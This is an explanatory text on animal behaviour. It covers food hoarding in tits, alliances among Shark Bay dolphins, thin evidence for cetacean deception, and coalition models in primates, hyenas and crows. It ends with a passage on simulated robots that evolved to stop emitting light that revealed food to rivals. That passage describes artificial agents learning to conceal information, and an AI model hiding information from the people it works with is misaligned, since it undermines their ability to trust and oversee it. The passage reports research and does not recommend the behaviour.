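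Brodin suggests that small birds face a trade-off in which abilities they invest in, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. On this view, hoarders invest in spatial memory, while great tits, which do not hoard, invest in innovation and learning from others. The hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, averages 2.25 cubic millimeters per gram of body weight in the most specialized hoarders, 1.17 in moderate hoarders and 1.04 in non-hoarders. In *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, Biegler, McGregor and colleagues found that coal tits, which hoard, remembered places for longer than great tits did, but did not remember more places or locate them more precisely.

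The case for a trade-off between hoarding and innovation is weaker. The hippocampus comparison has only ten data points and does not account for shared ancestry. Many of the stories about clever great tits come from the public, who mostly see the birds that visit gardens. In addition, North America's black-capped chickadee hoards food and also exploits new foods, including bees and roosting bats. Brodin thinks chickadees fill the role that great tits have in Europe, which would mean a hoarder can be inventive when it has the opportunity.

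The birds' way of life explains more. Hoarding tits spend the winter in small, stable flocks and defend a territory that contains their caches. Great and blue tits join loose flocks, range over a much larger area and eat almost anything they find. If they stored food, they would leave most of it behind as they moved.

### Body fat, moving on and year-round food

Animals can also store energy in their bodies. Small birds build up fat each day to survive the night, but extra weight makes it harder to escape a hawk. In the late 1950s, pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks in much of England. Great tits near Oxford then gained an average of 0.9 grams, about 5 percent of their lean weight, and lost it again when the hawks returned in the 1970s. Great tits in parts of Britain that had kept their sparrowhawks showed no such change.

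Storing food outside the body eases this problem. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, argues that hoarders can safely carry less fat because they can retrieve food late in the afternoon. Animals that do not have to fly can carry more weight, and some hibernate through the lean season instead. *Surviving Winter* models hibernation and food storing as two ways to leave more surviving offspring.

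Animals can also cope with food shortages by moving elsewhere, and even some hoarders do this. Nutcrackers leave their breeding areas in large numbers when the trees they depend on produce few seeds. In northern Scandinavia, great tits leave the forest in very cold weather and go to bird feeders near houses.

When food is available all year, storing may not be worth the trouble. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark's model shows why. Suppose a subordinate bird stores h items and can find another h₀ items in winter without having stored them. Its food supply is proportional to h + h₀, but the costs of hoarding multiply its chance of survival by e^(−kh), where k measures how costly each item is to store. In the version without a recovery advantage, the bird survives best when

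h = 1/k − h₀

If 1/k is 40,000 and the bird can find 10,000 items in winter anyway, it should store 30,000, or none if it can find 40,000. Real birds seem to follow this general pattern. For example, acorn woodpeckers in Central and South America reportedly store much less than those in North America.

### An urge to hide food

An animal can benefit from hoarding without working any of this out. O'Hagan and colleagues accidentally found evidence of a strong, automatic urge to hoard while trying to train coal tits on an unrelated memory task. When a bird chose wrongly, it got a piece of peanut soaked in quinine, which tastes bitter. The seven birds finished 71 percent of the plain pieces they took but only 22 percent of the bitter ones. They were as likely to hide an unfinished bitter piece as an unfinished plain one.

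In a second experiment, six birds could take larger pieces of bitter or plain peanut from a table. They hid 55 percent of the bitter pieces they picked up, although they could have dropped them and taken plain ones. Half an hour later they retrieved both kinds equally often and hid two-thirds of the retrieved pieces again. When the team colored the peanuts, three birds that had learned which color meant bitter never picked up a bitter piece. Coal tits can evidently reject bad food before picking it up, but they tend to hide pieces they pick up and don't finish.

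O'Hagan and colleagues call this behavior compulsive and automatic, but point out that selection could still favor it, since unpleasant food may be better than none in winter. Black-capped chickadees store more food when the days get shorter, a seasonal response that also requires no foresight.

These experiments do not show that the urge is inborn, because the coal tits were wild-caught adults that could have learned to store food before their capture. Hand-raised animals provide better evidence. The scrub-jays and ravens in the cache-protection experiments grew up in human care and still hid food. *Food caching by red foxes and some other carnivores* (1976) also used hand-reared foxes to study cache recovery. These animals probably did not need wild parents to teach them to store food, but they might have discovered the benefits for themselves. Separating an inborn urge from a learned one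 would require animals that had never stored food, watched another animal do so or gone hungry.

If the urge to hoard is inborn, hoarding would be instrumental in spreading the animal's genes, because animals that stored food left more descendants. The animal itself could hide food as a final goal, as scrub-jays seem to. Black-capped chickadees, like scrub-jays, can still learn to avoid places from which their food has disappeared.

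The tayra, a relative of the weasel, hides unripe fruit and eats it once it has ripened. This behavior could come from planning or from an inherited preference for hiding hard fruit. Human farmers are a clearer case of planning because they know why they store food. Wild apes do not seem to store food, so people probably did not inherit the habit from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Humans are the best example of an intelligent animal that began storing food because it understood the purpose of doing so, but they are only one species.

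## Alliances among male dolphins

Male bottlenose dolphins compete mainly for females. A female usually goes at least three or four years between surviving calves, so few are fertile at any one time. A single male also has trouble keeping a female from leaving and rivals from approaching in open water. In several populations, males deal with this by forming alliances. The most complex known alliances are in Shark Bay, Western Australia, where researchers have studied Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins since 1982. These alliances are puzzling because only one male can father a calf, so each ally helps guard a female that may bear another male's young.

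### Three levels of alliance

In a first-order alliance, two or three males herd one female in a consortship, which lasts from hours to weeks. The males swim behind or beside her and may threaten, charge or bite her. They also make a "pop" sound that induces her to stay close, according to *In pop pursuit*. Researchers identify these alliances by watching which males herd a female together. Some males keep the same partners for years, while others change partners between consortships.

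Males choose these partners almost entirely from their second-order alliance, a group of 4 to 14 males that take females from other groups and defend the ones they have. Adults rarely join or leave, and a group can last for decades. To identify these groups, researchers record from a boat which dolphins are together, then calculate an association index for each pair, which estimates the share of their time the two spend together, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). A clustering program then sorts the males into groups by these indices. *Cooperation-based concept formation in male bottlenose dolphins* (King, Connor and colleagues, 2021) reports that these groups contained the same males that the researchers saw herding and defending females together.

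A third-order alliance links two or more of these groups, which support each other in fights over females but almost never herd a female together. Researchers identify these alliances by testing whether males from different groups meet more often than chance would predict, and whether the groups fight on the same side. Some males spend as much time with a third-order ally as with members of their own group, so time spent together is not enough to tell the levels apart.

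Ties between groups can last for decades, but they can also change quickly. In *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops aduncus)*, Friedman, Krützen and colleagues (2023) followed three second-order alliances called KS, PD and RR from 2009 to 2014. KS and PD had been allies since at least 2001. In 78 surveys of RR males up to mid-November 2013, the researchers never saw them with either group except when feeding. Then, at the peak of the mating season, RR males suddenly began to associate with KS males. PD had recently lost two of its seven members, including one central to its tie with KS. The KS males might have been replacing lost support, but a single case isn't enough to establish that.

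Brothers might cooperate because helping a brother's offspring spreads genes they share, but unrelated allies have to benefit in some other way. *Cooperative partner choice in multi-level male dolphin alliances* (Gerber, Wittwer and colleagues, 2021) compared the second-order allies of 25 males with the other males each could have joined, an average of 54. Males that had spent more time together as adolescents were more likely to become allies, and most allies were close in age, but relatedness made no detectable difference. The study shows that unrelated males form alliances, but it is little evidence of whether a male would prefer a brother if he had one, because the average male had less than one close relative to choose from. Off Abaco in the Bahamas, males in the same alliance are more closely related than males in different alliances.

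### What a male gains from his bonds

*Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource* (Connor, Krützen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed records of 121 males from 2001 to 2006. The males belonged to 12 second-order alliances and five trios left over from larger groups. The researchers measured a male's success by the share of observation days on which he was in a consortship and by the length of his longest consortship in days.

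To measure a male's bonds within his group, they added up his association indices with the other members, leaving out sightings of feeding groups and consortships. They then divided the total by the highest total in the group, so the best-connected male scored 1. They scored bonds outside the group in a similar way. The table gives their estimates, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictor | Share of days in a consortship | Longest consortship |
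|---|---|---|
| Bonds within the second-order alliance | 0.73 (0.38 to 1.09) | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.35) |
| Size of the second-order alliance | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.25) | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.29) |
| Bonds outside the second-order alliance | 0.23 (−0.34 to 0.80) | 0.66 (0.20 to 1.13) |
| Size of the third-order alliance | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.11) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

These estimates are on logarithmic scales. The 0.73 means that the best-connected male in a group had about twice the odds (e^0.73 ≈ 2.1) of being in a consortship on a given day as a male with no bonds. His longest consortship was 2.8 times as long as the unbonded male's. Bonds outside the group were also associated with longer consortships, but not detectably with more days spent in them.

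Connor and colleagues think third-order allies act as insurance. The members of a group are often spread out, so when rivals attack, males from an allied group may be the nearest help. This would explain why a male's bonds with males outside his group seem to help him more in keeping a female than in getting one.

The evidence that group size doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that bond strength does. Bond strength varied among 102 males, but those males came from only 12 groups, so the study had few group sizes to compare. The males are also not fully independent cases, because the two or three males in a consortship all count as successful on the same days.

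The data are also correlational, since nobody can assign allies to wild dolphins at random. A strong, healthy male might be both a popular ally and good at holding on to a female, even if his bonds did not help him. *Distinct trajectories and predictability of individual grouping patterns in dolphins* (Frère, 2026) found that more sociable dolphins tended to live longer, which could mean that company helps dolphins survive or that healthy dolphins seek more company. Success might also strengthen bonds, if males that have herded a female together stay close afterwards.

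Gerber and colleagues provide some evidence about whether bonds or alliances come first. Bonds in adolescence came before adult alliances, and among 53 adults, bonds outside the mating season predicted which males worked together to herd females during it. These findings show how males choose partners, but not whether strong bonds bring them more females.

Herding a female does not guarantee offspring, and researchers can't yet tell how allies share matings. The University of Zurich's *Popular Male Dolphins Produce More Offspring* (2022) describes a study that combined 30 years of observations of 85 males with genetic paternity analyses of more than 400 dolphins. Males with strong bonds to many allies fathered the most calves, while males with more uneven bonds fathered fewer. The stability of a male's pair or trio made no difference. These results make it more likely that bonds matter for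 reproduction, but a male's health could account for both his bonds and his number of offspring.

### How males recognize their allies

Bottlenose dolphins each have a signature whistle, which works much like a name. Allied males do not have similar whistles, so a male has to learn which whistles belong to his allies. King and colleagues used these whistles to test how males classify their allies. They tested 14 males from KS, PD and RR, which had all become third-order allies by then. When a male was 100 to 150 meters from the boat, the researchers played an absent ally's whistle through an underwater speaker and filmed the male's response with a drone. Half of the 40 playbacks used a whistle from the male's own second-order alliance, and half used one from an allied group.

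Males responded to all 20 whistles from their own group and to 15 of the 20 from allied groups. Their responses to their own group's whistles lasted about 60 seconds longer (interval 33 to 86), and they swam about 20 meters farther toward the speaker (interval 8.5 to 32). The response did not detectably depend on how much time the two males currently spent together or how often they had herded a female together. Some males responded strongly to an ally even though researchers had never seen the two herd a female together.

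Long familiarity does not explain the difference, because most of the males had known one another since they were calves or juveniles, including those in different groups. King and colleagues conclude that males have learned to class the members of their second-order alliance as a team, based on a history of cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that group membership matters, but it is less clear that the strength of individual bonds doesn't matter. The interval for the difference in response time ran from 82 seconds shorter to 63 seconds longer for a pair that was always together than for a pair that never was, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

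King and colleagues also did not play the whistles of males that were not allies, so they can't tell whether males treat third-order allies differently from outsiders. Turning toward a whistle also takes little effort or risk, and a male might still favor his closest partners when helping means risking injury in a fight.

Males do sometimes take such risks by defending a female that an ally is herding, although they gain nothing obvious at the time. They may expect help in return. King and colleagues also suggest that hormones such as oxytocin, which promotes trust in humans, may strengthen the bonds. Allied males often surface and dive in unison, and *Allied male dolphins use synchronous displays to strengthen social bonds* (2025) cites experiments in which people who moved in step trusted each other more. A male dolphin may therefore value his allies for their own sake, much as scrub-jays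 seem to value hiding food, even if alliances evolved because they bring males more offspring.

### Why some populations have no alliances

Researchers have not confirmed any mating alliances among bottlenose dolphins in Doubtful Sound, New Zealand, or the Moray Firth, Scotland. In Sarasota Bay, Florida, many males form stable pairs but no larger alliances. Males there without a partner also father calves, though fewer than allied males do.

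Ermak, Brightwell and Gibson (2017), in *Multi-level dolphin alliances in northeastern Florida offer comparative insight*, reported the first second-order alliances outside Shark Bay, in Florida's St. Johns River. Of the 30 dolphins they identified as allied, 20 belonged to second-order alliances. *Dynamics of multilevel alliances in St. Johns River, Florida, Tamanend's bottlenose dolphins* (2025) describes how alliances there changed when a virus killed many dolphins between 2013 and 2015. Twelve pairs broke up because a partner died or disappeared. The share of allied males in second-order alliances fell from 68 percent before the outbreak to 55 percent during and after it. Some males found new allies, while others remained alone.

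Differences between populations are hard to explain because so much varies at once. For example, the dolphins of Sarasota and Shark Bay belong to different species, and populations also differ in body size and in how often females give birth. *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat* (Connor, Cioffi et al., 2017) largely avoids this problem by comparing 12 second-order alliances along 50 kilometers of Shark Bay. Trios accounted for 227 of 231 consortships (98 percent) in the open water of the north, but 23 of 62 (37 percent) among the shallow banks and channels of the south. Northern males also spent more of their time in consortships, even after the researchers adjusted for trios occupying three males per female instead of two.

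Southern males had fewer consortships than northern males, the opposite of what we would expect if they worked in pairs because females were plentiful. Trios could offer northern males more protection if predators are a greater danger there, and richer food could make it easier for three males to stay together. Neither explains well why even the most successful southern males spent less time in consortships. The size of the second-order alliance doesn't explain the use of trios either, because small northern groups formed trios almost exclusively, while a southern group that grew to 14 members continued to use both pairs and trios.

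The 2017 study instead favors the explanation that northern males meet rivals more often. There may be more dolphins in the north, and their calls probably carry farther in open water, so rivals can find them from a greater distance. A third male is then more useful as a guard. This explanation fits the results best, but the study did not measure how often males met rivals, and the evidence for lower numbers in the south was unpublished. Salinity, and perhaps food, also changes along this stretch of coast.

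Comparisons among populations give the explanation some support. Shark Bay and the St. Johns River have some of the highest reported densities of bottlenose dolphins. A shortage of fertile females does not seem to be enough to produce alliances, because populations in which females go more than four years between calves range from no alliances to several levels of them.

Body size may also affect whether males form alliances. Shark Bay males are barely larger than females, whereas Scottish males are noticeably larger and may be able to guard a female alone. In the Bahamas, male bottlenose dolphins that have allies often go alone to join groups of the smaller spotted dolphin and try to mate with the females. It takes about six male spotted dolphins to chase off one bottlenose dolphin, so the bottlenose males apparently leave their allies behind when they don't need them. Bostrom's account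 of instrumental goals would predict this kind of flexibility, but a simple learned or inherited rule could also produce it.

All bottlenose dolphins have large brains, so brain size can't explain why only some populations form alliances. Animals also don't need large brains to form societies with several levels. *Multi-level societies* (Camerlenghi and Papageorgiou, 2025) includes superb fairy-wrens and a cichlid fish among its examples, though their neighboring groups seem to unite mainly against predators and intruders. According to Friedman and colleagues, only humans and the Shark Bay dolphins are known to form strategic alliances between groups. Chimpanzee males form coalitions within their communities but are hostile to males from other communities.

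### The thin evidence for deception

If McNally and Jackson are right that cooperation favors deception, male dolphins should have much to gain from deceiving their allies. For example, a male could accept his allies' help in defending a female and then avoid fighting when they need his help. But there is very little evidence that cetaceans deceive their companions.

One of the few published discussions concerns captive orcas. *Orca Behavior and Subsequent Aggression Associated with Oceanarium Confinement* (Anderson, Waayers and Knight, 2016) draws on visits that Anderson and Waayers made in 1979 and 1980 to a petting pool at SeaWorld in San Diego. As ordinary visitors, they got to know four young orcas and saw little deception apart from what they call pranks. An orca named Kotar waited until curious visitors came close, then squirted them with a mouthful of water. Kotar and another orca,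 Kasatka, also took turns sliding onto a ledge as if they wanted a rub, then slipped away when someone approached.

Anderson and colleagues also cite more serious cases from John Hargrove, a former SeaWorld trainer, who described an orca that invited a trainer's touch and then struck or grabbed the trainer. They take such reports as proof that orcas can deceive, although elsewhere in the paper they write that orcas seem to practice only a low-level form of deception. The reports are weak evidence because an orca might want contact and then become irritated, and nobody counted how often the same invitation ended peacefully. Attacks by captive orcas on trainers also reveal little about how wild orcas treat one another.

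The low-level deception they mean is silent hunting. Some wild orcas specialize in hunting marine mammals and stay quiet while hunting, which makes them harder for prey to hear. This is concealment, like a jay hiding food behind a barrier.

Evidence may be lacking largely because cetaceans are hard to observe. To recognize deception, an observer has to know what the deceiver did, what its victim could perceive and who benefited. Hans Kummer could see all this from his cliff when the baboon groomed a young male behind a rock. Dolphin researchers often see a group for only a few minutes, and the animals do most things under water. King and colleagues saw each male an average of 30 times during the two years of the playback experiment. Many dolphin signals are sounds, and the team needed four underwater microphones to work out which animal had called. No one seems to have collected reports of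 deception from cetacean researchers, as Whiten and Byrne did from primatologists.

Cetaceans may also have fewer opportunities to deceive one another. Orcas share food instead of hiding it, so they have no caches to protect. Their echolocation can pass through objects that block light, which makes it harder to hide. Dolphins also seem to remember how others have behaved. National Geographic's *How female dolphins know which males to avoid* (2026) describes a study in which Shark Bay females were more likely to avoid males with a history of herding females, apparently because they recognized the males' whistles. If males similarly remember which allies failed to help them, a cheat could lose support for years. Drones and underwater microphones could help test this by showing whether males that avoid fights later get less help from their allies.

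## Coalitions among primates, hyenas and crows

Male dolphins form alliances mainly to take females from other groups and keep them. Primates, hyenas and crows often form coalitions against members of their own group, and they compete for rank and food as well as mates.

### How an alpha male fell

Pimu was the alpha, or top-ranking, male of a chimpanzee community in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* describes how he was grooming with a rival named Primus when, for no obvious reason, he bit Primus on the hand. Primus bit him in the face, and they began a loud, violent fight that two other males tried to break up. A coalition then came to Pimu, attacked him at once and killed him. The primatologists who published the case thought the attack was probably an opportunistic challenge for dominance.

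There is little sign that the attackers had planned the attack on Pimu. In the four other attacks within a community that observers saw from the start, the victim had approached the aggressors. Chimpanzees that raid a neighboring territory, by contrast, sniff the ground, stop to listen and silently stalk a victim before attacking. Chimpanzees may therefore set out intending to attack together, but the coalition against Pimu probably took advantage of a fight that had already begun.

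*Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* found that pairs of males that spent more time together in small parties were more likely to form coalitions, after accounting for rank and age. The estimated effect was 0.17, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.02 to 0.32, so it could be very small.

A group can change leaders without a violent overthrow. *Succession Dominates Alpha Male Replacement in Despotic Rhesus Monkeys* reports 11 changes of alpha male among rhesus macaques in China's Taihang Mountains and classes 8 of them as successions, in which another male took over after the old alpha had left or disappeared.

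### Who joins forces against whom

Researchers sort coalitions by the ranks of the allies and their target. In a conservative coalition, both allies rank above the target. In a bridging coalition, one ally ranks above the target and the other below it. In a revolutionary coalition, both allies rank below it.

*Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) compiles 19 sets of observations of male primates. Conservative coalitions were the most common type in 11 of them, revolutionary in 5 and bridging in 3. The table gives a selection.

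| Males observed | Conservative | Bridging | Revolutionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, Taï Forest | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Chimpanzees, Mahale Mountains | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Assamese macaques | 70 | 24 | 5 | 99 |
| Crested macaques | 88 | 24 | 16 | 128 |
| Bonnet macaques | 594 | 435 | 159 | 1,188 |
| Vervet monkeys | 15 | 19 | 28 | 62 |
| Rhesus macaques, first group | 11 | 1 | 15 | 27 |
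| Rhesus macaques, second group | 29 | 5 | 1 | 35 |

Revolutionary coalitions made up 62 percent of coalitions in one chimpanzee study, 26 percent in the other and 5 percent in Assamese macaques. The two chimpanzee studies recorded so few coalitions that chance might explain the difference between them. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups of rhesus macaques, which belong to the same species, so something about a group's circumstances must affect who attacks whom.

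Conservative coalitions are puzzling because either ally could probably beat the target alone. In an influential model from *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004), a coalition forms only if it is profitable for every member and strong enough to beat its target. Ihara points out that conservative coalitions are unprofitable under the model's assumptions, yet male primates form them more often than revolutionary ones.

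A study of the crested macaques in the table gives a possible answer. In *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022) followed two wild groups on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. They gave each male an Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses, and tracked it for 120 days after each coalition. Males that had joined a coalition later had higher ratings than males that had been its target. The gap was widest after 10 to 30 days and then faded. It was largest for revolutionary coalitions, but a small gap also followed conservative ones. Neumann and colleagues suggest that ganging up on a subordinate helps males keep a rank they would otherwise lose, perhaps by discouraging challengers.

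Higher-rated males were also more likely to father the 19 infants conceived during the study, so a gain in rank probably matters for reproduction. The analysis controlled for each male's age, current rank and general aggressiveness, but it can't rule out that males already rising in rank are more willing to join coalitions.

### A model of three rivals

Ihara's model explains why the same animals might attack a subordinate in one situation and the alpha in another. It has three animals, X, Y and Z, with fighting strengths x, y and z, where x is the largest and z the smallest. Two of them get into a fight, and the third can help either one or stay out. If animals with strengths f and h fight together against one with strength g, their chance of winning is

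s(f + h) / [s(f + h) + g]

The number s measures synergy. When it is above 1, two animals that fight together are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths.

In the first version of the model, each winner gains the full benefit b, as when a victory raises the rank of both allies. Each loser pays a cost c. An animal that stays out gains and loses nothing. Suppose Y and Z are fighting. X should help Y if the benefit times the chance of winning exceeds the cost times the chance of losing, which means that bs(x + y) must be greater than cz. Writing k for c/b, the condition is

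s > kz/(x + y)

If X, Y and Z have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and there is no synergy (s = 1), X and Y together beat Z five times out of six, and the condition becomes 1 > k/5. X should therefore help Y unless the harm from losing is at least five times the benefit of winning. X would do worse by helping Z, since together they would beat Y only four times out of six. By the same reasoning, Y should help X against Z, and Z should help X against Y if the harm from losing is less than twice the benefit of winning. Each animal prefers the stronger partner, so Y and Z never unite against X.

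In the second version, the winners divide a fixed prize equally, as might happen with food or chances to mate. Helping brings only b/2, so the minimum synergy that makes it worthwhile doubles. A strong partner still takes no larger a share than a weak one, so Y and Z both still prefer to side with X.

The third version divides the prize in proportion to strength. Y would get two-fifths of it with X as an ally, but two-thirds with Z. A stronger ally now improves the chance of winning but takes a larger share of the prize. The table shows a helper's average gain if the benefit is 1, losing subtracts 0.1 and the synergy is 2.

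| How winners benefit | Y helps X | Y helps Z | Z helps X | Z helps Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefit each | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Equal shares of a fixed prize | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Shares in proportion to strength | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The last row is the only one where Y and Z do better with each other than with X. There, backing Z instead of X lowers Y's chance of winning from 91 to 67 percent, but Y's larger share more than makes up for this.

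Dividing the prize by strength is necessary for a revolution in this model, but not sufficient. Y prefers Z to X only if the synergy s > 1 + k(x + y + z)/y, and Z prefers Y only if s > 1 + k(x + y + z)/z. With the values in the table, s has to exceed 1.3 for Y and 1.6 for Z. Without synergy, both would side with X. Revolutions therefore require that the weaker animals fight well together and that losing does them little harm.

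X can gain the most on average even when Y and Z unite. If each pair is equally likely to start a fight, the average gains with these values are 0.37 for X, 0.31 for Y and 0.19 for Z. With other values, the strongest animal gains the least, and selection could then favor weaker or less aggressive animals. Ihara suggests that this might explain the small canine teeth of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human lineage. That is speculative, since teeth are very indirect evidence of coalitions.

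The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In an earlier model by Ihara, losing carried no penalty and attackers could choose their victims, and only revolutionary coalitions formed. Nobody had tested the newer model's predictions when Ihara published it, and synergy would be hard to measure in the wild. The crested macaques partly fit the newer model. They seem to fight over rank, as in its first version, and 88 percent of their coalitions were conservative or bridging. But they also formed 16 revolutionary coalitions, while the first version predicts none.

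Recruiting a partner may help with many different goals, but the model suggests that the best choice of partner and target depends on how allies share what they win. An animal with the same goal may do best by joining the strongest animal under one sharing rule and by attacking it under another.

### Ravens and carrion crows

Ravens mate for life and defend a territory, but they don't breed until they are at least three or four years old, and sometimes not until ten or later. Until then they live in loose flocks and fight over carcasses and other rich food. *What constitutes “social complexity” and “social intelligence” in birds?* (Boucherie, Loretto and colleagues, 2019) reviews 30 years of research on these flocks. Ravens that never preen other ravens or sit with them lose most of their fights, while those with stronger bonds win more. Often a companion helps just by being nearby. Sometimes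 it joins in, and a raven may defend a close companion even against a higher-ranking aggressor.

*Third-party interventions of common ravens, Corvus corax* (Massen, Boucherie and Bugnyar, 2025) reports that wild ravens step into about 10 percent of fights. More than half of these interventions support the aggressor, and about a quarter support the victim. Ravens also interrupt about 10 percent of friendly contacts, such as preening. Boucherie and colleagues report that ravens with strong bonds of their own tend to target pairs that are still forming a bond and ignore pairs that have not started to. The intervening ravens may be preventing future alliances between rivals. Their choice of targets fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that they foresee those alliances.

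The evidence from carrion crows is more dramatic but comes mainly from one captive group. Holtmann, Buskas and colleagues filmed five unrelated, hand-raised young females (*Dominance relationships and coalitionary aggression against conspecifics in female carrion crows*, 2019). Within an hour and a half, the two highest-ranking birds attacked a lower-ranking one three times. Before the attacks, the top bird approached the second and called repeatedly, and the second responded with calls, bows and a fanned tail. They then chased the victim from opposite ends of the aviary.

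In the third attack, both pinned the victim down and pecked at its head. The third-ranking crow tried to help by pecking the attackers and pulling on the top bird's wing. The victim got away but was dead the next morning, and another low-ranking crow was dead two days later.

The victim had recently been rising in rank. Around the same time, the top bird began to break up contacts between the second- and third-ranking crows, much as ravens do. Holtmann and colleagues suggest that the top bird was securing its position, and that the second-ranking bird joined in to gain future support or because it feared punishment. Observations of one group can't establish the motive, and confinement may have made the attacks more severe. But one of the researchers also saw a wild crow in Munich start an attack that three others immediately joined, so captivity alone does not explain joint attacks.

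### Spotted hyenas and the question of brain size

In spotted hyena clans, females usually dominate and mothers pass their rank to their offspring. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* describes this inheritance of rank as convergent with that of many monkeys. A younger hyena typically ranks above its older siblings, so rank depends little on strength.

Coalitions mostly keep this order in place but occasionally overturn it. PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* describes the rise of Waffles, a physically unremarkable female who started at the bottom of her clan. Eli Strauss and Kay Holekamp studied such changes in 27 years of records from Kenya. Scientific American reports that rank reversals happened only 14 percent of the time, and that females with stronger coalitions with their top allies were more likely to rise. As with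 the dolphins, the records don't prove that allies caused females to rise.

Coalitions like these do not seem to require a primate's brain. *Evolutionary forces favoring intragroup coalitions among spotted hyenas and other animals* (Smith, Van Horn and colleagues, 2010) reviewed coalitions within groups in 49 species and found remarkably similar patterns in primates and other animals. Boucherie and colleagues point out that geese also support family members in conflicts. A large brain is also not enough to produce coalitions, since some populations of bottlenose dolphins have no known alliances and most cephalopods live alone.

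Group living and competition for resources explain more, but they can't explain everything. Many animals feed in groups and compete for food, yet Neumann and colleagues describe coalitions as occurring mostly in mammals, especially primates, and in some birds. Lasting allies also have to meet repeatedly, recognize one another and remember how past encounters went. The type of competition matters too. Pinyon jays live in flocks but often feed on crops too plentiful for one bird to monopolize, and Boucherie and colleagues suggest that the jays gain more from coordinating with their flock than from outcompeting its members.

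### Simple rules or knowledge of third parties

An animal choosing sides in a fight might know how the two fighters rank relative to each other, or who their friends are, which researchers call third-party knowledge. The animal might instead be following a simple rule.

Young ravens seem to begin with a simple rule of helping the aggressor, which is an easy way to end up on the winning side. Loretto, Fraser and Bugnyar (2012), in *Ontogeny of Social Relations and Coalition Formation in Common Ravens (Corvus corax)*, watched 12 hand-raised birds during their first year. For the first few months after leaving the nest, the ravens intervened in fights often and mainly on the aggressor's side. Later they intervened less and no longer favored aggressors. They supported siblings throughout, and birds that preened each other more also supported each other more (correlation 0.59, p = 0.003). Loretto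 and colleagues think the change may reflect a growing understanding of relationships. But the ravens could also be following another simple rule, helping whoever preens them, which requires no knowledge of other birds' relationships.

Spotted hyenas that join a fight support the higher-ranking animal, whichever one started it. Engh, Siebert and colleagues (2005), in *Patterns of alliance formation and postconflict aggression*, concluded that hyenas recognize relationships between other hyenas, based on their choice of allies and their attacks after fights. The choice of allies alone is weaker evidence, because a hyena might tell which fighter is dominant from how the two behave, or by comparing each fighter's rank with its own.

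An experiment with captive ravens avoids that last problem. Boucherie and colleagues describe how Jorg Massen and others played recordings that simulated one raven giving way to another, some matching the real hierarchy and others reversing it. The listeners reacted differently to the reversals, even when the recorded birds belonged to a neighboring group that they could see and hear but did not live with. They could not have learned those birds' ranks by interacting with them, so they had evidently learned them by watching or listening.

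Some animals also adjust their calls for help to the audience. Wild ravens under attack call more when a close companion is nearby and less when a companion of the aggressor is nearby. Chimpanzees exaggerate their screams if a listener ranks at least as high as the aggressor. Because the ravens call less near the aggressor's companions, they seem to know something about its friendships, though a victim might only have learned that calling in front of certain pairs of birds makes matters worse.

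Alliances can form without such knowledge. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated groups in which each member kept track only of its own attitudes toward the others. Attitudes started at zero. When a fight broke out, members that noticed it were more likely to help those they felt positively about, whatever the odds of winning. In the standard settings, members that won together raised their attitudes toward each other by 1, those that lost together raised them by 0.5, and opponents lowered them by 0.5. All attitudes slowly faded toward zero.

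Under some conditions, strong and stable alliances emerged, often suddenly, as the group grew larger or its members noticed more fights. An animal's success then depended mostly on its alliance and only weakly on its own strength. Gavrilets and colleagues compare the updating of attitudes to reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The simulation does not show that real animals work this way, and the playback experiment suggests that ravens know more than the simulation's rules require. But it does mean that a stable alliance is not by itself evidence that its members sought one for its benefits.

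## Evolved robots and trained language models

Biologists usually have to infer which selection pressures produced an animal's behavior, but researchers who work with artificial agents can set the pressures themselves and watch what develops. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an early experiment in which robots were selected only for finding food. Over the generations, the robots largely stopped emitting the light that showed others where the food was.

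### Robots that went dark near food

The robots were simulated, with physics closely copied from a real machine that had two tracks, a camera, floor sensors and a ring of blue lights. Groups of ten searched a square arena three meters wide that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, from the color of the paper beneath them. A robot gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

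Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the connections between 11 inputs, such as the amount of red or blue light in view, and 3 outputs, which controlled the two tracks and the blue light. The first robots had random genes. In every generation, the team ranked the 1,000 robots by score and bred the next 1,000 from the best 200, with some mixing and mutation of genes. They ran 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

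In the first experiment, the team made the robots flash blue light at random, half of the time, so the flashing was not a signal. But as robots got better at finding food and staying near it, more blue light came from the area around the food. After nine generations, robots tended to head for blue light.

To measure how much the light gave away, the team divided a robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them from most to least blue. They then recorded the share of the time that the food lay in each, p₁ to p₄. The uncertainty about the food's direction is

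H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

If the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant, H has its highest value, ln 4, or about 1.39. The information in the light is the proportion by which it reduces this uncertainty:

I = (1.39 − H)/1.39

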